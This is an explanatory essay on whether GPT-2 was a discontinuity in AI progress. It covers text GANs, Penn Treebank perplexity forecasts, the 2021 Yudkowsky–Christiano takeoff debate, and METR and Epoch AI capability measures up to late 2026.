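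People take in a face in a fraction of a second, but reading 200 words takes most of a minute. Zhou and colleagues expected a timed test for text to need much longer exposures. A reader also has more chances than a viewer to find a mistake.

Finally, much of a convincing portrait is local texture, such as skin and hair, and the layout hardly changes from one face to the next. StyleGAN's mistakes were often in parts that had to match across the picture, such as earrings. An article is convincing mostly because its distant parts agree. The nearest equivalent in images would be a picture of a crowd or a baseball game, which the GANs of 2018 drew badly. By that comparison, GPT-2's ability to stay on a subject for a page looks more impressive than StyleGAN's faces, though nobody has found a common unit for measuring the difference.

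### Why GANs failed at text

Researchers tried to repeat the success of image GANs with text, but largely failed. In a GAN for images, the generator uses the discriminator's feedback to adjust each pixel, for example by making it slightly brighter. A text generator has to pick one token or another, with nothing in between, so the usual calculation can't pass the feedback back through that choice.

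Some researchers got around this by treating the discriminator's output as a reward and training the generator by trial and error. But a generator starting from scratch produces gibberish and gets almost no reward, so it learns little. Most text GANs of this kind therefore trained the generator as an ordinary language model first, then switched to adversarial training. Other researchers had the generator pass the discriminator a blend of possible tokens instead of choosing one.

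The effort seemed worthwhile because GANs train on their own output from the start, so they should avoid a weakness of ordinary language models. Those models learn by continuing human text, but when they generate text they must continue their own, including its mistakes.

In *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018) found a way to score text GANs like language models. They showed the generator a stretch of real text, had it choose the next character 2,000 times, and used the proportion of times it chose each character as that character's probability. The table gives the results on text8 in bits per character, with exact scores for the GANs where they could calculate them.

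| Model | Bits per character (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Best language model listed | 1.19 |
| SeqGAN before adversarial training | 1.85 |
| SeqGAN after adversarial training | 1.99 |
| Recurrent GAN | 3.31 |
| Every character equally likely | 4.75 |

The best language model gave the correct next character a probability of about 44% on average (a geometric mean), compared with 25% for SeqGAN after adversarial training, which had made it worse. This test favours language models because they train on exactly this task and never have to continue from their own mistakes.

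Human ratings were slightly more favourable to GANs. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, asked people to score single sentences from 1 to 5 for grammar and clarity. Real sentences averaged 4.27. The best GAN averaged 3.49 and an ordinary language model 3.37, a difference within the variation between training runs. The two GANs that had not begun as language models scored 1.88 and 1.4. When the researchers searched for the best settings, they found that slow learning during the adversarial stage worked best, which left the GAN close to the language model it had started as.

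*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) explained that some earlier papers had reported success with GANs because they measured quality and ignored variety. A GAN that writes a few safe sentences does well on quality alone. Lowering an ordinary language model's temperature also raises quality and reduces variety. When Caccia and colleagues compared models at a range of temperatures, the language model beat the GANs they tested on real text at every level of variety, although they had used only a sixth as many trials to tune it as to tune their own GAN. *Training language GANs from Scratch*, published three months after GPT-2, reported a GAN that needed no pretraining and narrowed the gap, but by then the best generated text came from large language models.

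The stagnation of text GANs probably made GPT-2 look more sudden. Anyone who followed machine-generated media through GANs would have seen faces improve every year while text GANs produced broken sentences, and might reasonably have concluded that text was years behind. Meanwhile, ordinary language models were improving, but their developers mostly reported perplexity and test scores rather than pages of writing. This explanation is a guess, because nobody surveyed what people expected at the time. It would explain only why GPT-2 seemed sudden, not its lead on Penn Treebank, which is measured against other language models.

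### Comparisons made at the time

People mentioned text and image generation together in 2019, but hardly anyone compared how fast they had improved. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-2 announcement that the model, together with earlier results on synthetic images, audio and video, implied that fake content was getting cheaper to produce. It thought people would have to become more sceptical of online text, as they already had to be of images because of deepfakes. This claim is about misuse and would hold whether or not either technology had improved discontinuously.

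In *Fire Underwater*, an April 2019 post on the *London Review of Books* blog, Connolly rated GPT-2 and StyleGAN about equally. She found GPT-2's text relatively coherent but far from perfect, and StyleGAN's faces good but not perfect. Playing an online game that paired a real face with a StyleGAN one, she was right about 80% of the time on her first try and every time on the next five, after learning to look for bland backgrounds and lopsided features. Her main complaint was that newspapers had treated both systems as a menace. She made no claim about the pace of progress, but her post was the most direct comparison of quality from those months.

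The independent writer Gwern Branwen made a site, *This Waifu Does Not Exist*, that showed anime faces from StyleGAN next to text from GPT-2. It was a demonstration, with no measurements and no argument about trends. It was also uneven, because Nvidia had released StyleGAN in full, while Branwen had only the smallest version of GPT-2.

A year later, Microsoft Research's *A deep generative model trifecta* (2020) placed text and image generators on one timeline, by number of parameters rather than quality. BigGAN and StyleGAN appear between 10 million and a little over 100 million, well below GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Microsoft Research called GPT-2's writing near-human and argued that other types of generator, including GANs, could still gain a lot from larger scale. Size is a poor guide to quality when comparing the two fields, since StyleGAN generated its faces with a model about a sixtieth the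 size of GPT-2.

### The same scaling law for pictures

A fairer comparison would use the same kind of model for both. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, did this at OpenAI by training transformers to predict images one colour value at a time, just as GPT-2 predicts tokens. They used about 100 million pictures from the web, shrunk to between 8 and 32 pixels across. The prediction error followed

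$$L(C) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $C_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants, and $L_\infty$ is the floor below which the error cannot fall.

| Data | Floor | $\alpha$ | Reduction from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 by 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 35% of the error above the floor |
| Images, 16 by 16 | 2.64 | 0.16 | 31% of the error above the floor |
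| Images, 32 by 32 | 2.21 | 0.10 | 21% of the error above the floor |
| Text | unknown | 0.048 | 10% of the whole error |

The percentages can't show whether images or text benefit more from compute, because Henighan and colleagues could not estimate a floor for text, so its figure refers to the whole error, and the exponent for images changes with resolution. But the error fell smoothly in both, and the best model size for a given budget grew at a similar rate. They also found that small improvements close to the floor can matter. When they fine-tuned the image models to classify photographs, classification kept improving with model size even after prediction error had almost stopped falling.

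A smooth scaling law still allows image quality to jump over time, whether from greater scale (as with BigGAN) or from a new technique (as with Progressive GAN). The evidence for images is indirect, though. Henighan and colleagues studied transformers trained on tiny pictures, while the image generators of 2017 and 2018 were GANs, whose training could collapse when researchers enlarged them.

GANs later lost their lead. Goodfellow told Bauman this was in large part because they require training two networks against each other, which the methods that overtook them do not. As of late 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 can draw and edit photorealistic pictures from written instructions. It builds them by repeated prediction, much as GPT-2 builds a text.

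## Could the change have been predicted, and why do observers disagree?

In January 2019, someone could have guessed GPT-2's perplexity fairly well from past Penn Treebank records, but nobody seems to have predicted how well it would write. Observers mostly accept both points and disagree about which one matters.

### A forecast from January 2019

Metaculus' *Best Penn Treebank perplexity of 2019?* (2019), a question on a public forecasting site, opened on 19 January 2019, before OpenAI announced GPT-2, and drew 33 forecasters. Their final median was 39.6, and they gave a 50% chance to the range from 35.5 to 44.3. GPT-2's score of 35.76 fell just inside that range. But Metaculus resolved the question at 50.1, worse than the previous year's record of 46.54.

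That figure probably comes from *Mogrifier LSTM* (Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom, 2019), which reported a Penn Treebank perplexity of 50.1 in September 2019. The model is a recurrent network, an LSTM with an extra step in which the current word and the network's output for the previous word adjust each other several times before the usual calculation. It learned only from Penn Treebank's own training text. Dynamic evaluation, which adapts the model to the test text, lowered its perplexity to 44.8. Papers with Code, a site that listed benchmark records, marked GPT-2 as using extra training data and the Mogrifier LSTM as not using any. The question's rules therefore probably excluded both extra training text and adapting to the test text.

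Matthew Barnett later wrote that the forecasters had overpredicted progress, but he blamed this mostly on a failure of operationalization, meaning the way the question turned "progress" into an exact measurement. He cited a post-mortem by the AI researcher Daniel Filan. The effect of the rules is easy to see by comparing the forecast with the best scores of 2019 under different ones:

| What counts | Score | Place in the forecast |
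|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank training text only, no adapting | 50.1 | much worse than expected |
| Penn Treebank training text only, adapting allowed | 44.8 | slightly worse than the middle half of the forecast |
| GPT-2, with extra training text | 35.76 | near the better end of the middle half |
| A modified BERT from April 2019, with extra training text | 31.3 | among the best 22% of outcomes |

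Depending on the rule, the same forecast was too optimistic, about right or too pessimistic.

The forecasting question stayed open until 1 January 2020, so the final median includes predictions by people who could have known GPT-2's score. Extending the trend in the best scores from 2014 to 2018 would have given 37.6 for the end of 2019, close to the forecasters' answer.

The Mogrifier LSTM is a more informative comparison. The same trend line reaches its score of 44.8 in September 2018, so this model, the best trained only on Penn Treebank, was about a year late, while GPT-2 was 1.3 years early. This supports the view that GPT-2's lead came largely from using far more text. GPT-3 also looks less exceptional if the modified BERT's score of 31.3 counts as the previous record, which puts GPT-3 about one year ahead of trend by AI Impacts' formula, instead of 1.9.

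### The first reactions

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, described a largely negative response from academics who worked on language (*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard 2019). They thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to generate hype. Howard agreed that there was no real algorithmic leap, but called what OpenAI had shown "fundamentally qualitatively different" from earlier demonstrations. He said every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. He also argued that the hard part of developing a technology is often showing that a problem can be solved at all.

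Howard estimated that training a model like GPT-2 would cost about $100,000, including some trial and error. He scaled up from GPT-1, which had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors. If his estimate is roughly right, several laboratories could have afforded to build such a model in 2018 but chose not to. A forecaster would have had to predict that choice, and past perplexity scores would have been little help.

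Some researchers doubted that greater scale would achieve much more. Seven months after GPT-2, Melis and colleagues accepted that scaling up still brought tangible gains, but they believed that solving generalization, which is applying what a model has learned to new cases, would require better models, not just larger ones. They chose small datasets, where the quality of a model's design matters more than how much text it can absorb.

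Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took GPT-2's mistakes as a sign that it resembled a brain. In Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), he discussed the *Lord of the Rings* sample, in which characters appear and vanish without reason and it is unclear whether there are one or two Rings. He compared it to a dream, and argued that the two are alike because the brain is also a prediction machine. (Roughly) Daily's *By far, the greatest danger of Artificial Intelligence* quotes his conclusion that the best AI of 2019 was about as good as "a brain running at 5% capacity". He meant this partly as praise, because he believed that intelligence is mostly prediction and that a program that predicts text well is therefore a step towards general intelligence.

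A user of the forum LessWrong took a more cautious view in reply to the question *How does OpenAI's language model affect our AI timeline*. The user argued that GPT-2 was not reasoning about consequences and got its surprising results from simpler tricks and a lot of computing power. But the user still expected advanced AI somewhat sooner than before, because one new trick for reasoning, combined with similar computing power, might be enough.

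In the essay *Scaling hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen argued that simple networks acquire human-like abilities when they are large enough and train on enough varied text. Researchers had generally assumed that such abilities would require complicated designs. Branwen reasoned that a small network can get by with memorizing fragments and superficial patterns, but text from the whole internet contains so many different problems that, beyond some point, memorizing no longer works and the network has to learn something more general. Branwen's main evidence was that GPT-3 could learn tasks from examples in a prompt, though OpenAI had not designed it to.

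### The sceptics' case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, also thought GPT-2 wrote remarkably well. They denied that it understood anything.

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in 2020, Marcus called GPT-2's fluency a major advance and said it usually kept to a topic and to the people in a story. He then gave it simple situations to continue. Told that someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, GPT-2 gave a total of five. For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave 24 cookies. It correctly named Italian as the fluent language of someone who grew up in Rome, but it named Creole for Mykonos and English for Hamburg. On a small test Marcus made himself, it got about 20.6% right.

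Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had claimed that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus answered that comprehension is mainly interpretation, which means keeping track of who did what, where and why. People understand many sentences whose next word they would never have guessed. He concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

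Mitchell (2019), in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, made a similar case with better evidence. GPT-2 had scored about 70% on Winograd schemas, the questions about ambiguous pronouns. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI then showed that some schemas contain giveaways. In a sentence about lions eating zebras "because they are predators", a program can work out that "they" refers to the lions just because "lions" and "predators" often occur together. On a new set without such giveaways, GPT-2 scored 51%, about the same as guessing. Mitchell concluded that GPT-2 had "no world models whatsoever".

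The 51% result weakens the case that GPT-2's Winograd record was a step towards reasoning, but it did not show a lasting limit of the method. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, built in much the same way, scored 77.7% on the cleaned-up set with worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3 also solved every two-digit addition in their test, which suggests that GPT-2's failure on Marcus's trophy problem reflected a limit of that model rather than of text prediction.

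Mitchell and Marcus, both sceptics, praised GPT-2, but their praise is weak evidence of a jump in text quality in 2019 because they compared it with programs from more than twenty years earlier. Steady progress over that period could also have produced an enormous change. Mitchell wrote that going from Stu-Bot to GPT-2 was like going from a dripping faucet to Niagara Falls. Stu-Bot made up titles of scientific papers in 1995 from a table of word pairs. Marcus called GPT-2 an advance on any previous system, but his example of a previous system was a network from the 1990s that produced sentences such as "woman smash plate".

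### The exchange of 2021

The argument sharpened in November 2021, when LessWrong published a conversation between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about how abruptly advanced AI will arrive. Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of AI, expected sudden changes, while Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expected fast but mostly continuous progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, also by Alexander, treats the exchange as a successor to a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson predicted a gradual AI revolution, like the agricultural and industrial ones.

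Commenters used GPT-3 as their main test case. Barnett posted his graph of Penn Treebank scores and argued that GPT-3 was only a year or two early. He suggested it had drawn so much attention because OpenAI was good at marketing, but soon retracted the word "marketing". Branwen replied that OpenAI had barely publicized the paper and many early readers found it disappointing.

Branwen's main objection was that perplexity was the wrong thing to forecast, because a perplexity score doesn't show that a model will be useful when one with a slightly worse score is a toy. Branwen wrote an imaginary conversation with a forecaster who can always extend a straight line on a graph, but can't say when Winograd schemas will be solved, at what size a model will start to learn from examples, or how much money a small improvement is worth.

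Yudkowsky agreed and said this was why he had trouble finding bets with Christiano. He was not interested in a smooth graph of perplexity unless someone could connect it to the events he cared about. He suspected that the world could end even if many underlying trends were smooth in hindsight.

Christiano answered that he was happy to predict benchmark results, the jobs that AI does and the money people pay for it. He said Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought those were the wrong ones. Christiano also thought Branwen had caricatured forecasters, who usually extrapolate scores on tasks they care about rather than perplexity.

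### The missing measure

Barnett found it suspicious that the quality said to have jumped was hard to measure, while what was easy to measure had changed smoothly. He challenged those who claimed a jump to choose a surface quality that people care about, define it exactly and predict a break in its trend. He suggested using the chatbot Meena's ratings, which had closely followed perplexity.

The challenge was fair, but arithmetic is a partial answer to it, because arithmetic is easy to measure and GPT-3's scores on it rose abruptly, as Barnett acknowledged. Branwen's description of scores on practical tasks as "wildly jumpy" overstates the case, though. GPT-3's scores on trivia questions rose with every increase in model size, and most of the abilities OpenAI tested improved without a sudden jump.

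Neither side had the evidence it needed about the quality of a page of text, because nobody had compared GPT-2 with its predecessors in a blind test. Such quality can be measured, though it takes more work than measuring perplexity, so the lack of data is a weak reason to believe either that quality jumped or that it didn't.

Branwen also accused forecasters of choosing perplexity after the event, from among thousands of measures, because it happened to work. Another commenter disagreed, and described perplexity as a graded form of Turing's imitation game. In the original game, a program either passes for a person or fails. With perplexity, even a program that is nowhere near passing can get partial credit, based on how closely its predictions match what people write. Penn Treebank was also a standard test well before GPT-2, so forecasters did not pick it to make GPT-2 look ordinary.

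### Unpredicted and discontinuous

Branwen asked for a link to anyone who had predicted in 2018 that a model with 1.5 billion parameters would behave like GPT-2, and that one about ten times larger would learn from examples. Barnett didn't have one, but he pointed out that failing to predict something counts against a theory only if its supporters were making predictions about it. Few people on any side had made specific forecasts about language models.

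An event can also be hard to predict without any break in the underlying trend. Suppose a river rises 10 centimetres a day towards the top of a bank whose height nobody has measured. People can predict next week's water level but not the day the town will flood, and the damage will appear suddenly even though the river kept rising at the same rate.

One commenter used the game of Go to show what a useful forecast would need. Go programs have Elo ratings, which convert into a chance of winning:

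$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Here $d$ is the program's rating minus its opponent's. Suppose a program gains 100 points a year. Four years before it matches a human champion's rating, it wins about 9% of games against the champion, and four years after, about 91%. Someone who knows both ratings can forecast that change long before it happens. At 400 points a year, the same change takes two years and feels sudden, but it is just as predictable.

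Forecasters of language models had a trend in perplexity, but they did not know which perplexity corresponded to a readable page or a correct sum. They could use the trend to predict GPT-2's perplexity, but not whether it would write a readable story about unicorns.

Another commenter argued that a reliable way to predict a model's abilities from its size would be worth a lot of money, so if nobody was using one, such prediction was probably too difficult. The commenter cited OpenAI's decision to spend heavily on larger models as a possible exception. That decision was a kind of prediction that scale would broadly increase ability, and it was correct.

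This is a good argument that people didn't know how abilities depend on size. It has no bearing on how fast text quality was improving before 2019, and a result can surprise everyone without being ahead of the earlier trend.

### Trends made of separate discoveries

Branwen also objected to treating a trend as an explanation. In Branwen's account, a long smooth trend consists of many S-shaped curves, each for one technique that improves quickly and then levels off. The trend continues only if someone finds the next technique in time. Before AlphaGo, Go programs that relied on an older search method had nearly stopped gaining on human champions. Saying that AlphaGo continued the trend in ratings leaves out the discovery that kept it going.

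A commenter suggested testing the idea that progress comes from separate discoveries by looking at how often jumps occur. If new techniques arrive independently of old ones, a much better one should sometimes appear before the old one has levelled off, and cause a jump. If such jumps are rare, progress is probably more gradual than that idea implies. But the commenter added that a powerful technique might start off worse than the one it eventually replaces, so nobody would notice a jump when it appeared.

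The transformer fits that second possibility fairly well. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so its invention in 2017 could have made GPT-2 possible without causing a large break in the record that year.

### From nothing to something

A commenter also argued from revenue, supposing that GPT-3 was the first language model to be sold successfully, so that a graph of revenue would stay at zero for years and then suddenly rise. Barnett answered that every new product goes from no revenue to some revenue, so this can't distinguish AI from ordinary products whose sales then grow gradually. The commenter replied that the starts and ends of trends are often more useful for understanding causes than the smooth stretches between them, and gave the example of the value of horses, which changed course with the invention of stirrups and again with the car.

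Both points are reasonable, but the example is weaker than it looks. The Gradient reported in early 2020 that AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game built on GPT-2, was raising $16,000 a month from its users, so people were already paying for GPT-2's writing before GPT-3 existed. The date of the first sale also depends on when a company decides to sell, and OpenAI charged for access to GPT-3 after giving GPT-2 away.

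A rise from nothing is more informative when researchers have measured the same ability in several models. GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right, while smaller versions got almost none right on the same test. This is more informative than the rise from no revenue to GPT-3's first revenue.

### When a continued trend is news

Branwen and Christiano agreed that GPT-3 was important partly because it showed that scaling trends continued when many people had expected them to break. Branwen stressed how much this shocked people who had dismissed "naive" scaling. Christiano said the pessimists had relied on weak arguments.

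In 2019, Melis and colleagues did not believe that scaling up alone would be enough, Marcus wanted different approaches, and Mitchell said she would bet against getting a conversational computer like the one in *Star Trek* just by adding layers and data. Another large improvement from scale gave people with such views a reason to reconsider, but it changed very little for those who already expected the trend to continue.

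Barnett pointed out a problem with his opponents' argument. If the news about GPT-3 was that the trend had continued, then GPT-3 supported extrapolating trends and could not also be evidence that trends are useless. Branwen's position survives this objection only if it separates the trend in perplexity, which continued, from the abilities that came with it, which nobody had forecast. His position then depends heavily on how closely perplexity and abilities are connected.

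### What a lower error buys

The blogger nostalgebraist doubted that prediction error and useful abilities were closely connected, but was less excited than Branwen. In 2020, nostalgebraist called the GPT-3 paper disappointing in the title of a post, and described GPT-3 as essentially a bigger GPT-2. In a later post, nostalgebraist warned that even larger language models might disappoint people too. A steady fall in prediction error does not guarantee a steady gain in anything users care about.

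The arithmetic of averages shows why. Suppose that an ability such as adding numbers affects one token in every 1,000 of ordinary text. (The figures are invented.) If a model raises its probability for those tokens from 10% to 90%, its average error falls by

$$\frac{\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.1}{1000} \approx 0.0022$$

That is about an eighth of one percent of GPT-3's error, which is 1.76 per token according to the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues. Nobody would notice it on a graph. A model could reduce its error by much more by getting slightly better at guessing common words, and readers might see no difference.

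The weak link between perplexity and ability can therefore support opposite expectations. Branwen feared that a small improvement in perplexity might hide an important new ability, while nostalgebraist suspected that a large improvement might bring nothing of interest. GPT-3's results include examples of both. It learned to add, but it still did no better than guessing at whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

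In early 2020, Nostalgebraist had also criticized one of the sceptics' arguments, Marcus's claim that models like GPT-2 do not capture how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts. A language model works only with words, without access to what they refer to, so the same complaint would apply to any fact about meaning and to a language model of any design. It would not apply to a neural network that writes captions for pictures. Marcus's argument was therefore about the task GPT-2 was trained on and gave no reason to give up on neural networks.

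### Later forecasts

Forecasts on fixed benchmarks have since given both sides some evidence. Prieto (2023) reviewed 111 Metaculus questions about AI that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. He found no overall tendency for forecasters to expect too much or too little progress, though the results varied between categories of question.

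In contrast, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that forecasters badly underestimated a year's progress on MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The true results were far out in the tail of their predictions, and experts also underestimated the progress. A well-defined measure therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast, particularly when the benchmark is new and there are few past results to extrapolate from.

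Penn Treebank was becoming less useful as a benchmark. In September 2021, two months before the exchange on LessWrong, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus forecasters to predict the best perplexity score on it by the end of 2024 (*What will be the best perplexity score by a language model*). The median of 18 forecasters was 19.9, barely better than the 20.5 that GPT-3 had already achieved. Metaculus later annulled the question, so it can't show whether the old trend would have held.

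Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a measurable question they disagreed on, which was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it less than 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given this outcome about twice the probability that Christiano had, the result is mild evidence for Yudkowsky's view of AI progress, but very little evidence about what happened to text quality in 2019.

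## Can one scale compare GPT-2 with earlier and later models?

Two research organisations have each put language models from different years on a single scale. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, times people on a set of tasks and uses those times to estimate the length of task each model can complete. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, combines scores from dozens of separate tests. Both give a better picture of progress since 2019 than any single test. But METR's series begins with GPT-2, so it has no earlier trend to compare GPT-2 with, and Epoch AI's method has much the same problem.

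### Why most tests last only a few years

A test cannot separate two models if both get every question wrong or both get nearly every question right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0%, although GPT-2 is much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns. According to Epoch AI, models tend to reach top scores on a new test within one to three years. Researchers then switch to a harder test and stop reporting scores on the old one.

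Perplexity avoids this problem because it gives a meaningful score to any model that assigns probabilities to words. The perplexity data that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected in 2024 go back to 2012, making theirs the one long series that begins well before GPT-2. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its own pretraining had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. But perplexity doesn't show which tasks a model can do, which is what METR and Epoch AI wanted to compare.

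### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced METR's measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. No existing test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025 (Second Thoughts, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*), so METR combined three sets of tasks, 170 in all.

| Set | Tasks | Time a skilled person needs | Example |
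|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a model's training script run faster |

METR had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. It relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks. Each model then made about eight attempts at each task, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

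$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the chance is 50%. If a model has a horizon of one hour and $\beta$ is 1, it has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task.

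The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, and a model doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

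Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2's horizon at 2 seconds and o3's at about 110 minutes. Between 2019 and 2025 the best model's horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. dmccreary's *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's data, gives more exact figures of 2.4 seconds for GPT-2 and 8.9 seconds for GPT-3.

On those figures, the horizon grew 3.7-fold, or 1.9 doublings, in the 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3. One doubling every 207 days would have given about 2.3. GPT-3 was therefore two or three months behind the trend projected from GPT-2 on METR's scale, but it was well ahead of trend on Penn Treebank perplexity.

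This is weak evidence against a jump in 2020, because METR's measurements are least reliable for GPT-2 and GPT-3. METR wrote the short SWAA tasks to measure these two models, and neither scored on anything longer. GPT-2 couldn't attempt the longer tasks because its context was too short for METR's software. Kwa and colleagues assumed it would fail them all, because the far more capable GPT-3 had. For GPT-3 they used a later stand-in, as OpenAI no longer offered the original. Some of the short tasks were also multiple-choice questions that a model could get right a quarter of the time by guessing. Kwa and colleagues say this affects the horizons of only GPT-2 and GPT-3, and makes no real difference to the long-run trend.

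### The horizon since 2025

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. It kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because retesting them would have required substantial changes to the software. The doubling time for the whole period was 196 days, the same as METR's latest figure with the old tasks. For models since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131, so the estimate depends a good deal on the choice of tasks.

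The strongest models later became hard to measure because they were failing too few of METR's tasks, the opposite of the problem with GPT-2. METR needs both failures and successes to estimate a model's horizon. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks.

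METR added new, harder tasks for its November 2026 update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.4-fold at the rate METR first reported. Progress is more uneven on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who considered none of the tests useful.

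The increase from GPT-2's 2.4 seconds to 27 hours is about 15 doublings in under eight years, though METR measured the two values with different tasks.

Extrapolating the recent growth rate back to 2019 would be a mistake. *Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons for models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. These horizons stayed close to METR's trend until GPT-4, then grew more slowly. Over the whole period, they doubled every 373 days. The comparison is rough because the tasks covered more subjects than METR's, but it suggests that much of the recent speed probably comes from step-by-step reasoning and tool use, neither of which contributed to GPT-2's success.

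### Joining tests into an index

Epoch AI's approach links models through the tests they share, so nobody has to time people. Suppose an older model has taken tests A and B, and a newer one has taken B and C. Their scores on B show how far apart the models are, and the newer model's scores on B and C show how much harder C is than B. Together these give an estimate of how the older model would have done on C.

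Ho, Denain and colleagues applied this idea to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that model $m$'s score on test $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on the test rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of all three that best fit the scores. Since many sets of values would fit equally well, the researchers fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1.

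GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. The table shows the scores the formula gives them on WinoGrande and two invented tests.

| Test | Difficulty | Slope | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0 | 1 | 83% | 93% |
| Harder test (invented) | 2 | 3 | 23% | 88% |
| Very hard test (invented) | 5 | 3 | 0.004% | 0.09% |

The gap in capability is the same in every row, but the gap in scores is 10 points on one test, 65 on another and almost zero on the last. Someone who saw only the middle row might think GPT-5 was a huge leap.

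Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It draws on 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

A single number can't capture every difference between models. Claude models, for example, do better at programming than their overall capability implies, and worse at tests with images. But the index tracks METR's time horizon fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and they give a formula for converting one to the other. Applying it to METR's time horizons gives GPT-2 a capability of about 0.37 and GPT-3 about 0.72. These figures are rough, and they add no new evidence about GPT-2 because they come from METR's measurements.

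### Looking for a break

Ho, Denain and colleagues also used their scale to look for sudden changes in pace. They fitted two straight lines to the capabilities of models that were the best available at release, letting the computer choose the date where the lines meet. They counted a change as an acceleration if the later line was at least twice as steep as the earlier one.

In simulations, this method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. In the real data, it put the break in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The new pace was 1.95 times the old one, just short of the threshold. METR later used Epoch AI's index in a study of Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that study found a speed-up of about 1.9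 times since October 2025.

The method is poorly suited to detecting the kind of jump that people attribute to GPT-2. Suppose capability rises by 0.35 units a year, one model arrives 0.7 units ahead of the trend, and progress then continues at the old rate. By AI Impacts' formula, that is a two-year discontinuity. But the slope is the same before and after the jump, so a test that compares slopes could easily miss it.

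### Nothing before GPT-2

METR has no results for any model before GPT-2. The oldest model in Ho, Denain and colleagues' list of notable models is GPT-4, from March 2023.

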